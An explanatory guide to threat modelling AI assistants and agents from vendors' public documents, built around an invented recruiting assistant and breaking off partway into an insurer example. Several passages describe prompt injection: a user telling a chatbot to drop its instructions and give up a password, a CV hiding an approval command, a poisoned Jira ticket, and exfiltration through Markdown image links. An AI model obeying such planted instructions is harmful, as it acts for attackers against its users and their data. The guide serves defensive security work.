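# Threat modelling AI products from their public announcements

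## What a deployed AI product is made of and what outsiders can see

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. The people who build a system usually do this, working from its design. Security teams also have to do it for AI products that somebody else built and whose design they cannot see.

Suppose a company is about to switch on a vendor's AI assistant for its recruiting department. Its security team has the vendor's launch post, a short demo video and the public manuals. According to the post, the assistant reads job applications as they arrive, answers managers' questions about candidates and books interviews. The video shows an email arriving, a summary of the applicant appearing beside it and a calendar invitation going out. The manuals explain how an administrator connects the mailbox and the calendar. Even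 without source code or an architecture diagram, the team can infer some of the design, because vendors build products of this kind from much the same parts.

### The usual parts

The central component is the model, in this case a large language model, which takes a text and generates a continuation one small piece (a token) at a time. Few vendors train their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used AI agents, meaning products in which a model carries out tasks with limited human involvement. Outside the large AI companies and the Chinese developers, most of these products ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine of the 30 let the customer choose among providers. If the recruiting vendor doesn't name its model, the team can still make a reasonable guess that it belongs to one of these three families.

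On its own, the model has no information about the company or its applicants. The product supplies this in the input it puts together for each request. The input includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, which tools it may use and what it should refuse. Retrieval adds documents or records that the product fetches before the model answers, such as the job description and the candidate's earlier emails. Memory adds material kept from previous sessions, such as a note that a certain manager only interviews in the mornings. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, warns that malicious text in memory can keep affecting later sessions and that poor separation between users can expose one person's data to another.

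A tool is a function that the model can call to read from or act on another system. The model outputs a request that names the function and its arguments, ordinary software around the model carries out the call, and the result goes back into the input for the next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Third-party tools add a risk because the model takes each tool's description as input, and Google notes that a deceptive description can lead an agent to make harmful calls.

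A trigger is the event that starts the agent. Often it is a question from a person, who is waiting for the answer and may notice if it is odd. But Staufer and colleagues list six products whose agents can start on an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and run with no human involved. If the recruiting assistant works this way, anyone who knows the address for applications can start it.

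Every tool call also runs under some identity, with that identity's permissions. The assistant may use the account of the manager who asked, or it may have its own account with wider access. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several customers' data at once, although the normal interface limits each customer to their own. An attacker who can steer that model can reach other customers' data without breaking the interface's restriction.

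The display of a model's output is an easily overlooked security risk. Models commonly write their answers in Markdown, a light formatting notation that the user's browser or app turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the browser has to fetch it from an address, and a manipulated answer can include confidential text in that address. The fetch then sends the text out of the company, even if the assistant has no tool for sending anything. Google therefore treats the display as a security boundary.

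Logs record what went into the model, what came out and which tools it called. Ten of the 30 agents in the index provide detailed traces of their actions, but for many of the enterprise products it is unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

### How much of this is public

The index is also the best available measure of what an outsider can learn, because its makers worked under roughly the same conditions as the recruiting company's security team. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents, opened accounts where they could, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

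Researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 of them, about one in six. Among the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 had no public information. If both counts treat a blank in the same way, the other 1,110 fields contain only 92 blanks. Vendors publish a fair amount about what their products do and much less about how they protect them. Enterprise products, the kind a company's security team most often has to judge, had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants.

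HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate work in a customer database, are an example of what outsiders can and cannot see. Staufer and colleagues established from public sources that Breeze runs on OpenAI models, that customers build agents by filling in prompt templates, and that actions need human approval by default, although agents started by an automatic trigger can run in the background without it. They also learned that the firm PacketLabs had done a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), but HubSpot had published neither the method nor the results.

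The index uses "None" for a feature confirmed to be absent and "None found" for one its makers could not find, a distinction worth copying. Four products in the index run autonomously and have no documented way to stop them, though they may well have an undocumented one. The index covers prominent products up to the end of 2025, most of them from large companies, so a small vendor's public record could easily be thinner than these figures suggest.

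### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the weakness that most shapes the threat model of an AI product, and it arises because the model receives its whole input as one stream of text. An attacker uses text to make the model follow their instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types that text into the product. Brauchler gives the example of a chatbot whose system prompt contains a password and an order to keep it secret. A user who tells the chatbot to drop its earlier instructions and hand over the password may get it.

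In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, so they need no access to the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that scores CVs for recruiters. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction as though the recruiter had written it. The recruiting assistant in the example above also routinely reads CVs from strangers.

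David C's title refers to SQL injection, an older fault in which an attacker enters a database command into, say, a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command, so whatever the visitor types is treated as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that process has no boundary between instructions and data that developers could enforce. They can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking outside text as untrusted or by training the model to give priority to their own instructions. David C doubts that the problem will ever go away entirely, and advises anyone who cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job.

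It is less clear how often prompt injection succeeds in practice. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its ten main risks for applications that use language models, with prompt injection first for the third year running. Yet according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but recorded incidents would also be rare if practitioners overrate the threat.

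Either way, designers should take OWASP's advice to assume that the model will at some point follow the wrong instructions, and to limit what it may do and where its output may go. This approach suits an outside analyst because manuals often list tools and permissions, whereas only seven of the 30 products in the index document any defence against injection.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

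Security teams reason about these parts together by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the components, stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that moves between them. A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where data or requests pass between parts or parties that the analyst trusts to different degrees. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, uses rectangles for services the organisation runs, circles for outside parties and dashed lines for trust boundaries. One of its diagrams traces a request from a user's browser to an entry point, which checks who the user is and what they may see, then passes the request to a text generator or a searchable store of documents. The browser counts as low trust and the entry point as medium. The model and the databases count as high trust because the organisation controls them.

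A first sketch of the recruiting assistant would show data flowing from the applicant to the mailbox, from the mailbox into the model's input, and from the model to the calendar and the manager's screen. One trust boundary, drawn as a dashed line, clearly belongs between the applicant and the mailbox. Placing the model is harder, and here Brauchler contradicts the textbook. He would treat the model itself as a potential attacker and deny it anything one would not give an attacker, especially when it processes untrusted data.

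The disagreement is over what "control" means. An organisation can run a model on its own servers and still let strangers write half of its input. Brauchler's placement is safer for any product that reads outside content. David C passes on a rule of thumb for applying it, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's application would have only the stranger's rights, so it could not book interviews in a manager's calendar, which is the feature the vendor is selling. An analyst can spot this kind of conflict from a launch post.

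Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points to another boundary, at the step where the product assembles the prompt from instructions, retrieved documents and memory. Microsoft warns that assumptions about trust build up unnoticed there. Outsiders probably see less of this step than of any other part of the diagram.

### Four questions, asked from outside

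Most threat modelling follows four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, puts them in this order:

1. What are we working on?
2. Which problems could arise?
3. How will we deal with those problems?
4. Have we done this work well?

The last question in Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by 15 practitioners including Shostack, is whether the job was "good enough". The first question used to be "What are you building?", a wording that survives in Packt's *How To Use This Book*. Shostack dropped "building" because it pushes a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, and "you" because it sounded like an outside consultant talking.

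The recruiting company's security team is in the same position as the outside consultant, because it is not working on the assistant and cannot change the design. The team has to expand the first question to ask what the vendor has built, what evidence there is for each part, and what the company is about to connect it to. The answer is a diagram of inferences, each labelled with how well the evidence supports it.

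Microsoft's guidance contains a serious objection to threat modelling from public announcements. Microsoft holds that threat modelling only works on the system as it actually operates, not on the simplified version in the design documents, and a launch post is much simpler than a design document. Insiders also work from a partial picture, which partly answers the objection. The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing "representations" of a system and advises against searching for one perfect representation.

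The customer also knows things the vendor does not. Staufer and colleagues observe that the maker of an enterprise platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, while the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. The recruiting company knows which mailbox it will connect, who can write to it and what else is in the same account. An outside threat model is therefore likely to be strongest where the product meets the company's own data and weakest inside the vendor's service. Since Microsoft considers AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, some of the failures that matter will be in places the team cannot see.

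Outsiders also have fewer ways to answer the third question. Shostack's options are to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. A buyer who cannot redesign the product can mitigate a risk by connecting fewer tools, granting narrower permissions and requiring approval, or eliminate it by leaving a feature off. To answer the fourth question, a developer can compare the threat model with the code, but an outsider has to test the product, with permission, or ask the vendor.

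### Who does this work

Shostack says that all threat modelling "is done from a perspective", and that it goes better when people say which one. A buyer's security team needs to decide whether to switch the product on, with which settings, and what to ask the vendor first. It should consider as many harms as it can, because it will still have to deal with any it misses. The No Starch Press chapter recommends that such teams assess suppliers before adopting a technology and continue afterwards.

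A red team is a group hired to attack an organisation's systems as a real adversary would. Its time is short, so it wants a ranked list of things to try, and it can tolerate some wrong guesses because testing will rule them out. Independent researchers look for a flaw that they can demonstrate, report and publish. In 2025 such researchers showed that Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, could treat content on a web page as commands. Their legal position depends on the vendor; 18 of the 30 products in the index have a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reported flaws) or another disclosure programme.

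Attackers can work from the same public material. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this stage reconnaissance. Attackers need only one path that works and can be wrong about everything else. Some prepare for a long time. The No Starch Press chapter describes a 2024 fraud in which criminals used the email account of a mining company's chief executive to order transfers worth millions of dollars. They had begun preparing almost a year earlier by setting up a fake hotel, with a lobby, room service and housekeeping, to get at the guests' computers through the Wi-Fi.

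## Collecting the public record

Reconnaissance on an AI product seldom requires long effort or deception, because vendors publish much of what an outsider wants to know. They write launch posts to win customers, manuals to help them set up the product, and legal documents because contracts or regulators require them. What a document reveals depends largely on its intended readers.

### Marketing material

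Launch posts and press releases list a product's functions, from which an analyst can infer its triggers and tools. If the recruiting assistant reads applications "as they arrive", incoming email probably triggers it. The verbs need careful reading, because an assistant that "helps managers schedule interviews" may send invitations itself or only draft them. If it only drafts them, it may have no tool for writing to the calendar. Launch posts mislead mostly about timing and scope, since vendors announce features before they ship and describe several editions under one name.

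A demonstration video adds the order of events, showing what starts the assistant, what it fetches and whether anybody clicks to approve an action. Pausing the video may also reveal a settings menu or a list of connected applications. Vendors can stage a demonstration or overstate what the product does, and even an accurate demonstration may run in an account with every feature switched on.

Customer success stories describe actual deployments, so they name systems that product pages leave vague. If a retailer explains that it connected the recruiting assistant to its personnel database and a shared drive, the team learns that both connections are possible, but not that they are common, because the retailer may have paid for custom work.

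### Manuals, permissions and prices

Administrator manuals are usually the richest source, because administrators need the exact names of a product's settings, defaults and connections to configure it. API manuals add the individual functions that other software can call and the data each one accepts. Both describe the installation as the vendor intends it. The public project page of OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, presents a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices and answers on the chat services they already use. A reader can place a trust boundary at each chat service from that description, but it would not have revealed the exposed control panels described in PromptRiskDB's *Search Open Technical Databases*. In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of these panels open to the public internet, some with no login, and through them reached credentials for services such as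 Slack and Telegram.

Permission and consent screens appear when an administrator connects the product to a mailbox or calendar, and manuals often reproduce them. They are strong evidence of which tools the assistant has and whose identity it uses, because the mail system enforces the permissions they list. In Microsoft Graph, the interface other software uses to access Microsoft 365, reading mail and sending mail are separate permissions. A delegated permission covers what the signed-in user can see, while an application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator narrows it. Products often request more permissions than they use, but the unused ones still matter for a threat model because an attacker who steers the assistant gets whatever the administrator granted.

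Release notes give dates and version numbers for features and separate previews from finished ones, but they omit some changes. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes comparing successive versions of security products and finding fixes that the vendors had made quietly. A team that reads only the notes will miss such changes. A feature in the notes may also not have reached every customer if it is being rolled out gradually.

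Pricing pages show how a product's editions differ. A charge per message suggests a person typing into a chat, while a charge per run suggests an agent that works in the background. Vendors often reserve detailed logs or central login for more expensive editions, so a safeguard described in the manual may be missing from the edition the recruiting company is about to buy. The page can also be wrong for a customer whose contract differs from the listed terms.

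### Compliance documents, job advertisements and advisories

A subprocessor list names the outside firms that handle customer data for the vendor. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm processing personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor, which gives vendors a reason to keep the list current. The list is often the best public clue to which model a product uses. An entry for OpenAI or Anthropic narrows the choice of model family a good deal, but an entry for Amazon Web Services is less informative because Amazon hosts models from several developers. The list may cover all the vendor's products, and a vendor that runs an open model on its own servers has no model provider to name.

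A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, safety tests and remaining weaknesses. It covers the model in more depth than any other public document. But the developer usually isn't the recruiting vendor, which chose the system prompt, the tools and perhaps an older version of the model. The card's test results therefore need checking before they can be applied to the product.

Trust centres are web pages where vendors gather certificates, audit summaries and security policies. They tend to show hosting regions, encryption, login arrangements and data retention periods. The scope of each certificate is the main thing to check, because it may cover the vendor's older software but not the AI feature. A bare mention of a penetration test, like the one for HubSpot's Breeze, leaves the same doubt about what was covered.

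Job advertisements and engineering blogs reveal the parts of a product that customers never interact with directly, such as the database behind retrieval or the framework that runs the agent loop. MITRE ATLAS (2026) notes that company blogs often contain more practical detail than academic papers, including the frameworks in use and some information about interfaces. Job advertisements are weaker evidence because they may describe a system that the vendor hopes to build or one that another team runs.

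Past security advisories show where a product has failed. One Amazon bulletin concerns version 1.84 of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an add-on for a code editor, and MITRE ATLAS cites it as a case in which attackers compromised a legitimate package. An analyst can learn from it that part of the product runs on the developer's computer and that attackers can get in through updates. An advisory normally describes a flaw the vendor has since fixed, so it points to weak areas but doesn't prove that the product is still vulnerable. A vendor with no advisories may have a secure product, or it may not publish advisories at all.

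### The evidence log

Notes from a dozen kinds of document soon become hard to tell apart unless the team records each claim in the vendor's own words, along with its source. The entries in this example are invented and concern the recruiting assistant.

| Exact claim | Source | Published / read | Edition and version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reads every application as it arrives" | Launch post, second paragraph | 14 Sept / 5 Oct 2026 | Not given | Released |
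| "Requires permission to read and send mail" | Administrator manual, mailbox page | 21 Sept / 5 Oct 2026 | Enterprise, 4.2 | Released |
| "Sends rejection emails automatically" | Release notes | 30 Sept / 6 Oct 2026 | Enterprise, 4.3 | Preview, off by default |
| "Soon it will check references too" | Demonstration video, 3 min 10 s | 14 Sept / 6 Oct 2026 | Not given | Promised |

The exact wording matters because a paraphrase can add inferences. The second row, for example, shows only that the administrator must grant the permission, so "The assistant sends email" would be a plausible but wrong summary. Whether version 4.2 uses the permission is a separate inference, which the team should record elsewhere with its own confidence label.

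The status column prevents the common error of diagramming a promised tool as though attackers could already reach it. Previews need their own status because an administrator may have switched one on early. The log needs both dates because the vendor may edit the page after the team reads it, and a saved copy settles later arguments about what the page contained. When two sources disagree, the team keeps both rows in the log until it finds out why. News articles that rewrite the same press release count as a single source.

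The log should also record failed searches, marked "None found" as in Staufer and colleagues' index, with the places searched and the date. The team can then ask the vendor about each one.

### How ATLAS records the same work by attackers

The catalogue itself needs a version number in the log. Its release 2026.07 contains three entries that match the work described so far, all revised on 27 May 2026:

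- AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases, covers papers, preprints and technical blogs. Attackers use them to learn how and where an organisation uses AI, and then to pick a target or tailor an attack.
- AML.T0003, Search Victim-Owned Websites, covers the target's own pages, which may hold technical details of its AI products along with the names, roles and contact details of key employees.
- AML.T0095, Search Open Websites/Domains, covers social media, news sites and search engines. Its subentry for code repositories dates from April 2026.

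The first two entries date from May 2021, and MITRE added the third in November 2025. MITRE notes that after using AML.T0095, attackers may plant malicious text through a public-facing application. A stranger who has learned which mailbox the recruiting assistant reads could do this by sending it a job application containing such text.

All three carry the maturity label "Demonstrated". MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced these labels in September 2025 to record how much evidence supports each technique. The lowest, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the highest, "Realized", means that real attackers have used it. insidejob's unofficial copy of the entry, *Search Victim-Owned Websites*, explains "Demonstrated" as shown in research or controlled environments. The subentry for technical blogs is labelled only "Feasible".

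The case studies fit those labels. PromptRiskDB, which republished the catalogue's cases in May 2026, links eight to AML.T0000, all exercises by researchers or company red teams. Its *Search Victim-Owned Websites* links two more exercises to AML.T0003. In one, from June 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks showed that an outsider could put malicious instructions in a support ticket in Atlassian's Jira, and that an AI agent used by the receiving company's staff might later carry them out with internal permissions.

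Some real attackers do read public material about their targets. MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of conventional attacks, has a parallel entry for victim-owned websites and names Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, among those who searched such sites before breaking in. Reading a web page leaves little trace, so a report on an AI incident may not mention it. MITRE D3FEND, the companion catalogue of defences, links no digital artifact (a file, log or similar object that a defender could watch) to *Search Victim-Owned Websites*, *Search Open Technical Databases* or *Search Open Websites/Domains*.

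ATLAS separates these techniques from Active Scanning (AML.T0006), in which the attacker interacts with the target, for example by emailing an organisation's service address and studying the reply for signs that an AI agent runs the inbox. MITRE labels Active Scanning "Realized". Interaction with the target also distinguishes testing from collecting evidence. Sending the recruiting vendor's assistant a trial application, or asking the live product about itself, is testing and needs permission.

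### Whether vendors should publish less

For the first two techniques, MITRE's mitigation AML.M0000 advises organisations to limit technical information about the AI in their products, and to consider limiting locations, researchers' names and department structures, from which outsiders could infer the rest. PromptRiskDB's copy gives narrower advice for technical publications, which is to limit the connection between the approaches organisations disclose and the models, data and algorithms they run in production. According to ATT&CK, preventive controls cannot easily stop this kind of reading, which leaves reducing the amount and sensitivity of the material as the main defence. PromptRiskDB lists no mitigation for AML.T0095, perhaps because organisations have little control over other people's websites.

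The release of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, is evidence that published detail can be enough to work from. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a smaller version and a technical description but withheld the full model. Researchers at Brown University replicated the full model from that information and open-source material before OpenAI released it. However, copying a model is different from breaking into a product. The case also counts against secrecy, because withholding the model did not keep the capability out of other hands for long.

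Elze goes further, arguing that secrecy was never lasting protection. His firm, TrustedSec, used language models to analyse five commercial endpoint products, which monitor a company's computers for attacks. Work that had taken skilled reverse engineers weeks took days, although people still had to check the output. He calls a defence that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction". Some vendors refuse to sell to researchers or require a minimum number of seats. Elze thinks this mainly hinders legitimate scrutiny, because attackers can find copies in customer trials, code repositories and badly configured storage.

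Elze's results come from an internal evaluation that gives no figures for the individual products, and they transfer only partly to AI assistants. Endpoint products make many decisions on the customer's computer, so their rules must be stored there, where someone can extract them. A hosted assistant can keep its system prompt, filters and retrieval logic on the vendor's servers, where an outsider sees only behaviour. The argument applies better to browser extensions, locally installed agents and configuration files. Elze also observes that attackers can use a finding within days, while vendors need weeks or quarters to get a fix to every customer. If so, slowing attackers even temporarily has some value while a known flaw remains unfixed. That is a reason to delay the details of an advisory, but a poor reason to hide a product's permissions permanently.

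Buyers lose more when vendors withhold information than MITRE's advice allows for. The recruiting company cannot narrow a permission it doesn't know about, or leave off a feature that the vendor never documented. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors already publish little about their safeguards. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for triggers, tools, permissions, subprocessors and safeguards, most of which an attacker can usually learn by signing up as a customer. Vendors can follow MITRE's advice on credentials, internal addresses and the names of individual engineers without harming buyers, who have no use for them. Some vendors share audit reports only under a confidentiality agreement, which works well enough for a large customer but shuts out independent researchers.

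The recruiting company also adds to the public record if it agrees to appear in a vendor's success story. Strangers can then learn which assistant reads its applications, and the company may not be able to have the page removed from the vendor's website later. It can ask the vendor to leave out the names of connected systems, or decline to take part.

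## Inferring the parts of the system from what is claimed

For each claim in the evidence log, the team asks what must exist for the claim to be true. Suppose the recruiting vendor writes that its assistant "remembers how each manager likes to work". A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the product must store those preferences somewhere and put them back into the model's input later. The team can add a store to its picture of the product even though the vendor never mentioned one.

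Most claims fit several designs, which often differ in what an attacker could do with them, so the team lists the possible designs next to the component. Without that list, analysts tend to assume the design they last worked with. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter who has published a guide to testing AI applications, warns that testers often won't know the architecture.

### Claims and the parts they need

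The table applies the question to five common claims. The last column names the public document most likely to separate the rival designs.

| Claim | What must exist | Rival designs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cites your documents" | Retrieval, or another way for documents to enter the model's input | A search on every question; a search the model chooses to run; files the user attaches; web search | Manual pages on connecting sources |
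| "Remembers" | Stored memory that outlasts the session | A search of past conversations; a summary added to every new input; saved facts; ordinary business records | Settings for viewing and deleting memory |
| "Works in the background" | A trigger, and credentials that work with nobody present | An outside event; a schedule; a long task that a user started | The manual's list of triggers |
| "Updates the record" | Write access to the system that holds the record | A tool the model calls; ordinary software that files the model's output; a change that waits for approval; an agent that clicks through the screens | Permission lists and approval settings |
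| "Respects your permissions" | The user's identity passed on with each request, or a filter | A live look-up as the user; an indexed copy with copied permissions; a filter on the user's name; a limited account for the agent | Consent screens and notes on synchronisation |

An AI product that cites sources in its answers usually uses retrieval. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, a guide for developers, describes two versions. In the first, the model has a search tool and decides when to use it. In the second, the application sends every user input to the document store before sending it to the model. In the first version, an attacker who steers the model can also steer what it looks up.

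A product can cite sources without searching company documents. Microsoft says Copilot, its assistant for office work, gives citations for answers that may draw on the user's work data, a web search or files attached to the question. If a presenter uploads a contract during a demonstration and the assistant cites it, the team has learned nothing about company-wide search.

Claims about memory can cover designs that differ more widely. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025), a software developer's note on reverse engineering by Shlok Khemani, compares two chat products as they worked in September 2025. Anthropic's Claude started each conversation blank and had two tools for searching the user's past chats. OpenAI's ChatGPT put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Text from one ChatGPT conversation could therefore reach later ones without a search, although the list of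 recent chats that Khemani examined included only the user's messages, not the model's replies. Willison confirmed that Claude had the two tools by asking it to list them, which was a small test of a live product.

One vendor may also run several kinds of memory at once. In the same week, Anthropic announced a second memory for Team and Enterprise accounts, built on a summary that users can view and edit. OpenAI also had two kinds. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) quotes a help page from that spring which gave free accounts saved memories but reserved the use of past chats for paying customers. The claim that ChatGPT "remembers" was therefore true of both free and paid accounts.

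"Works in the background" can also describe more than one design. In its announcement of autonomous agents, Microsoft wrote that agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, could react to events without human input or run on an hourly, daily, weekly or monthly schedule. If an arriving email triggers the agent, the sender decides when it runs. If the agent runs on a schedule, the email waits for the next run, perhaps alongside other people's messages.

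An agent that is claimed to run in the background also needs at least one predefined action and credentials that work when nobody is there to sign in, though announcements tend to leave both out. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that a trigger sends the agent a payload, a message with details of the event and sometimes instructions, and that the agent then chooses among actions its maker has already defined. According to the same page, the agent can use only its maker's credentials, and people who use the agent may reach data through the maker's access. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a similar warning shown before publication, and parameters the maker can use to narrow which events start the agent.

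An inference from such a rule can become outdated. A Microsoft notice that itelio republished announced a public preview, due on 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on the end user's credentials. A team that had learned from the older page that background agents run on their maker's credentials would now have to check which kind of trigger its vendor used.

If a product "updates the record", some part of the system must have write access, but it need not be the model. The model might only return a few fields, which ordinary software checks and files. A vendor might also write "updates" when a person has to approve each change. Claims about replying to email are similarly ambiguous. According to the threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source set of agent skills that software maintainers run on their own machines, Magpie drafts emails but never sends them. Summarising this as "Magpie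 replies to people who report bugs" would wrongly imply that it can send email.

Permissions allow the widest choice of designs. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot fetches data through Microsoft Graph and reaches only what the signed-in user may already open. A product that searches its own indexed copy of the company's documents cannot rely on the original system to refuse a request, so it must copy the permissions too or limit access some other way. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a service for building such indexes, describes four approaches. In the simplest, the application passes the user's or group's identity as a piece of text, and the search returns only documents that carry the same text. This is only as safe as the application that supplies the identity. The other three check the user's sign-in token against permissions or sensitivity labels copied from the source.

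Copied permissions can go out of date, so someone who loses access to a document may still find it through the assistant until the index updates. For SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, the same documentation appears to contradict itself about when this update happens. According to one passage, the automatic refresh covers items that inherit their permissions from a folder or library, but according to another, inherited changes require an explicit refresh.

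Copying documents into an index also requires a separate identity, often one with broad permissions. According to the Azure documentation, indexing SharePoint requires the Sites.FullControl.All permission. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) builds a similar index with Sites.Selected, which limits the application to chosen sites. Vendors using either design could truthfully advertise that they respect users' permissions, but an attacker who took over the indexing identity would gain far more access under the first.

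An agent may act with its own permissions instead of the user's. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm's account of Microsoft's plans, describes Copilot Studio agents that run under their own accounts (a feature still in preview) and have their own mailboxes. If a vendor says that such an agent "respects permissions", the team should ask whose permissions it means.

### Four confidence labels

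Each inference gets one of four labels, according to the kind of evidence behind it:

- Stated: a source says so about this product, and the log holds the exact words.
- Implied: the claimed function could not work without it.
- Typical: the function could work without it, but products of this kind usually have it.
- Guess: the team thinks it likely or possible, and has no better reason.

To check an "implied" label, someone on the team tries to describe a working product that makes the claim true without the component. If they can, the label is too strong, usually because the inference is too specific. For example, a claim that a product "remembers" implies some store, but not a summary that the product adds to every conversation. The team should label the store and the summary separately so that a guess doesn't look like a deduction. An inference that rests on another inference can't have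 a stronger label than the one it rests on.

A "typical" label needs a named source for what is usual. In Staufer and colleagues' index, eight of the 13 enterprise products act through connectors to customer databases and update the records in them, so write access to customer records is typical for an enterprise agent. Event triggers are a closer call. The index lists them for six products, all enterprise platforms, which is slightly under half of that group. The list leaves out HubSpot's Breeze, although the same paper describes its agents as starting automatically too. Such counts include only what researchers found and classified, so they are probably too low for features that vendors document badly.

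The labels record why the team believes a claim, so that a colleague can check the reason. They do not measure probability. A claim labelled "stated" may be false if marketing staff were describing next year's version, and one labelled "typical" may be nearly certain.

Apache Magpie's threat model uses similar marks, called provenance tags. "Documented" means the claim appears in a file that the maintainers wrote and keep with the project's code. "Maintainer" means a member of the project's management committee has confirmed the claim on the record. "Assumption" means the claim is a cautious default that nobody has ratified, and "inferred" means the writer drew it from the code or from the absence of a feature.

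The two schemes overlap only partly, because Magpie's writers work from inside the project. "Stated" covers both "documented" and "maintainer", but its standard is looser. A launch post qualifies as a source, while Magpie requires a citation to a particular file. "Inferred" resembles "implied" but rests on different evidence, because an outside team cannot read the code. Magpie has no equivalent of "typical" because its writers can look at their own product instead of relying on what other products usually do. An "assumption" comes closest to a guess, except that Magpie's writers choose it to err on the side of caution.

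Outsiders should copy Magpie's rule that "an inferred claim never licenses closing a report". Nobody at Magpie may dismiss a reported flaw because of an inference or, under the project's strict policy, an assumption. For an outside team, this means that an implied, typical or guessed feature can add a threat to the list but cannot remove one. If the team only guesses that the recruiting assistant cannot send email, the threat of an attacker making it send email stays on the list. The lists get long, and a red team with two weeks still has to decide what to try first, but it can rank a threat lower without deleting it.

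Magpie also ties each assumption or inference to a numbered question. An outside team that does the same ends up with a list of questions for the vendor. Magpie's maintainers answered their questions until all 36 properties they claim for the project were either documented (27) or confirmed by a maintainer (nine). They also ran about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts blind through a draft of the threat model, then narrowed three claims. Buyers can do something similar with the vendor's past security advisories by checking whether their own component list would have included the part that failed.

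### Filling gaps from the usual enterprise shape

Claims alone leave gaps, because vendors rarely announce a login page or a log file. Published descriptions of how companies usually build these products can suggest what is missing. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, lists what consultants at the security firm SpecterOps usually find when they test enterprise AI systems: a web front end, APIs, identity providers (the services that check who a user is), data stores, connections to other online services, browser sessions, internal tools and an outside model provider. Most of these systems, he says, are some version of a chatbot. The user types into a web application, which sends prompts to the provider and may also connect to email, ticketing systems or customer records.

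For the recruiting assistant, the team would use this list to add a web application for managers, the login service behind it and an API between the two, each labelled "typical". Cisco's guide adds smaller parts that are easy to forget. A product that searches documents has to convert them to plain text, split them into pieces and load them into a database, and each step handles the documents. Some products also cache responses, which creates another store of company data.

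The usual shape can also lead the team to add parts that the product does not have. Van Tuyl's list ends with an outside model provider, so an analyst who follows it would assume that company data goes to another firm. But Microsoft states that customer data in Microsoft 365 Copilot stays within the Microsoft 365 service boundary. Magpie differs even more from the usual shape. It runs inside an agent program on the maintainer's own computer, so it has no server and, in its default installation, opens no network port. An analyst who assumed it had a web front end and a hosted database would probably overlook the files on the maintainer's disk.

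Van Tuyl bases his description on companies that hire his firm, SpecterOps, which sells the kind of testing he recommends. Small vendors and products that run on a user's own machine may be rarer among its clients than in the market. He also presents the chatbot as the common case, so a team that uses his list to model an event-triggered agent may add an unnecessary user interface and leave out the credentials the agent needs.

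Anything taken from the usual shape should therefore stay labelled "typical" until a document about the product confirms it. It is most tempting to treat it as confirmed when the diagram looks complete. Van Tuyl's closing questions are a better test of completeness. He asks what identity the system has, what it can read, what it can do and what happens when someone abuses that access. If the first three can't be answered from the component list, the list still has a gap.

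### A worked example: the insurer's assistant

The vendor, the product and the announcement in this example are invented. A software company sells an assistant to insurers, and the security team at one insurer has to judge it before the claims department switches it on. The announcement reads:

> Our claims assistant reads claim emails and their attachments as they come in, checks them against your policy documents, drafts replies for your team and updates the claims system. It remembers earlier cases and uses them as context for every claim.

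The team works through the announcement phrase by phrase, then adds the parts that the vendor left out.

| Words in the announcement | Inferred part | Label | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reads claim emails" | Mailbox that feeds the model | Stated | The insurer's own mailbox, or copies forwarded to the vendor |
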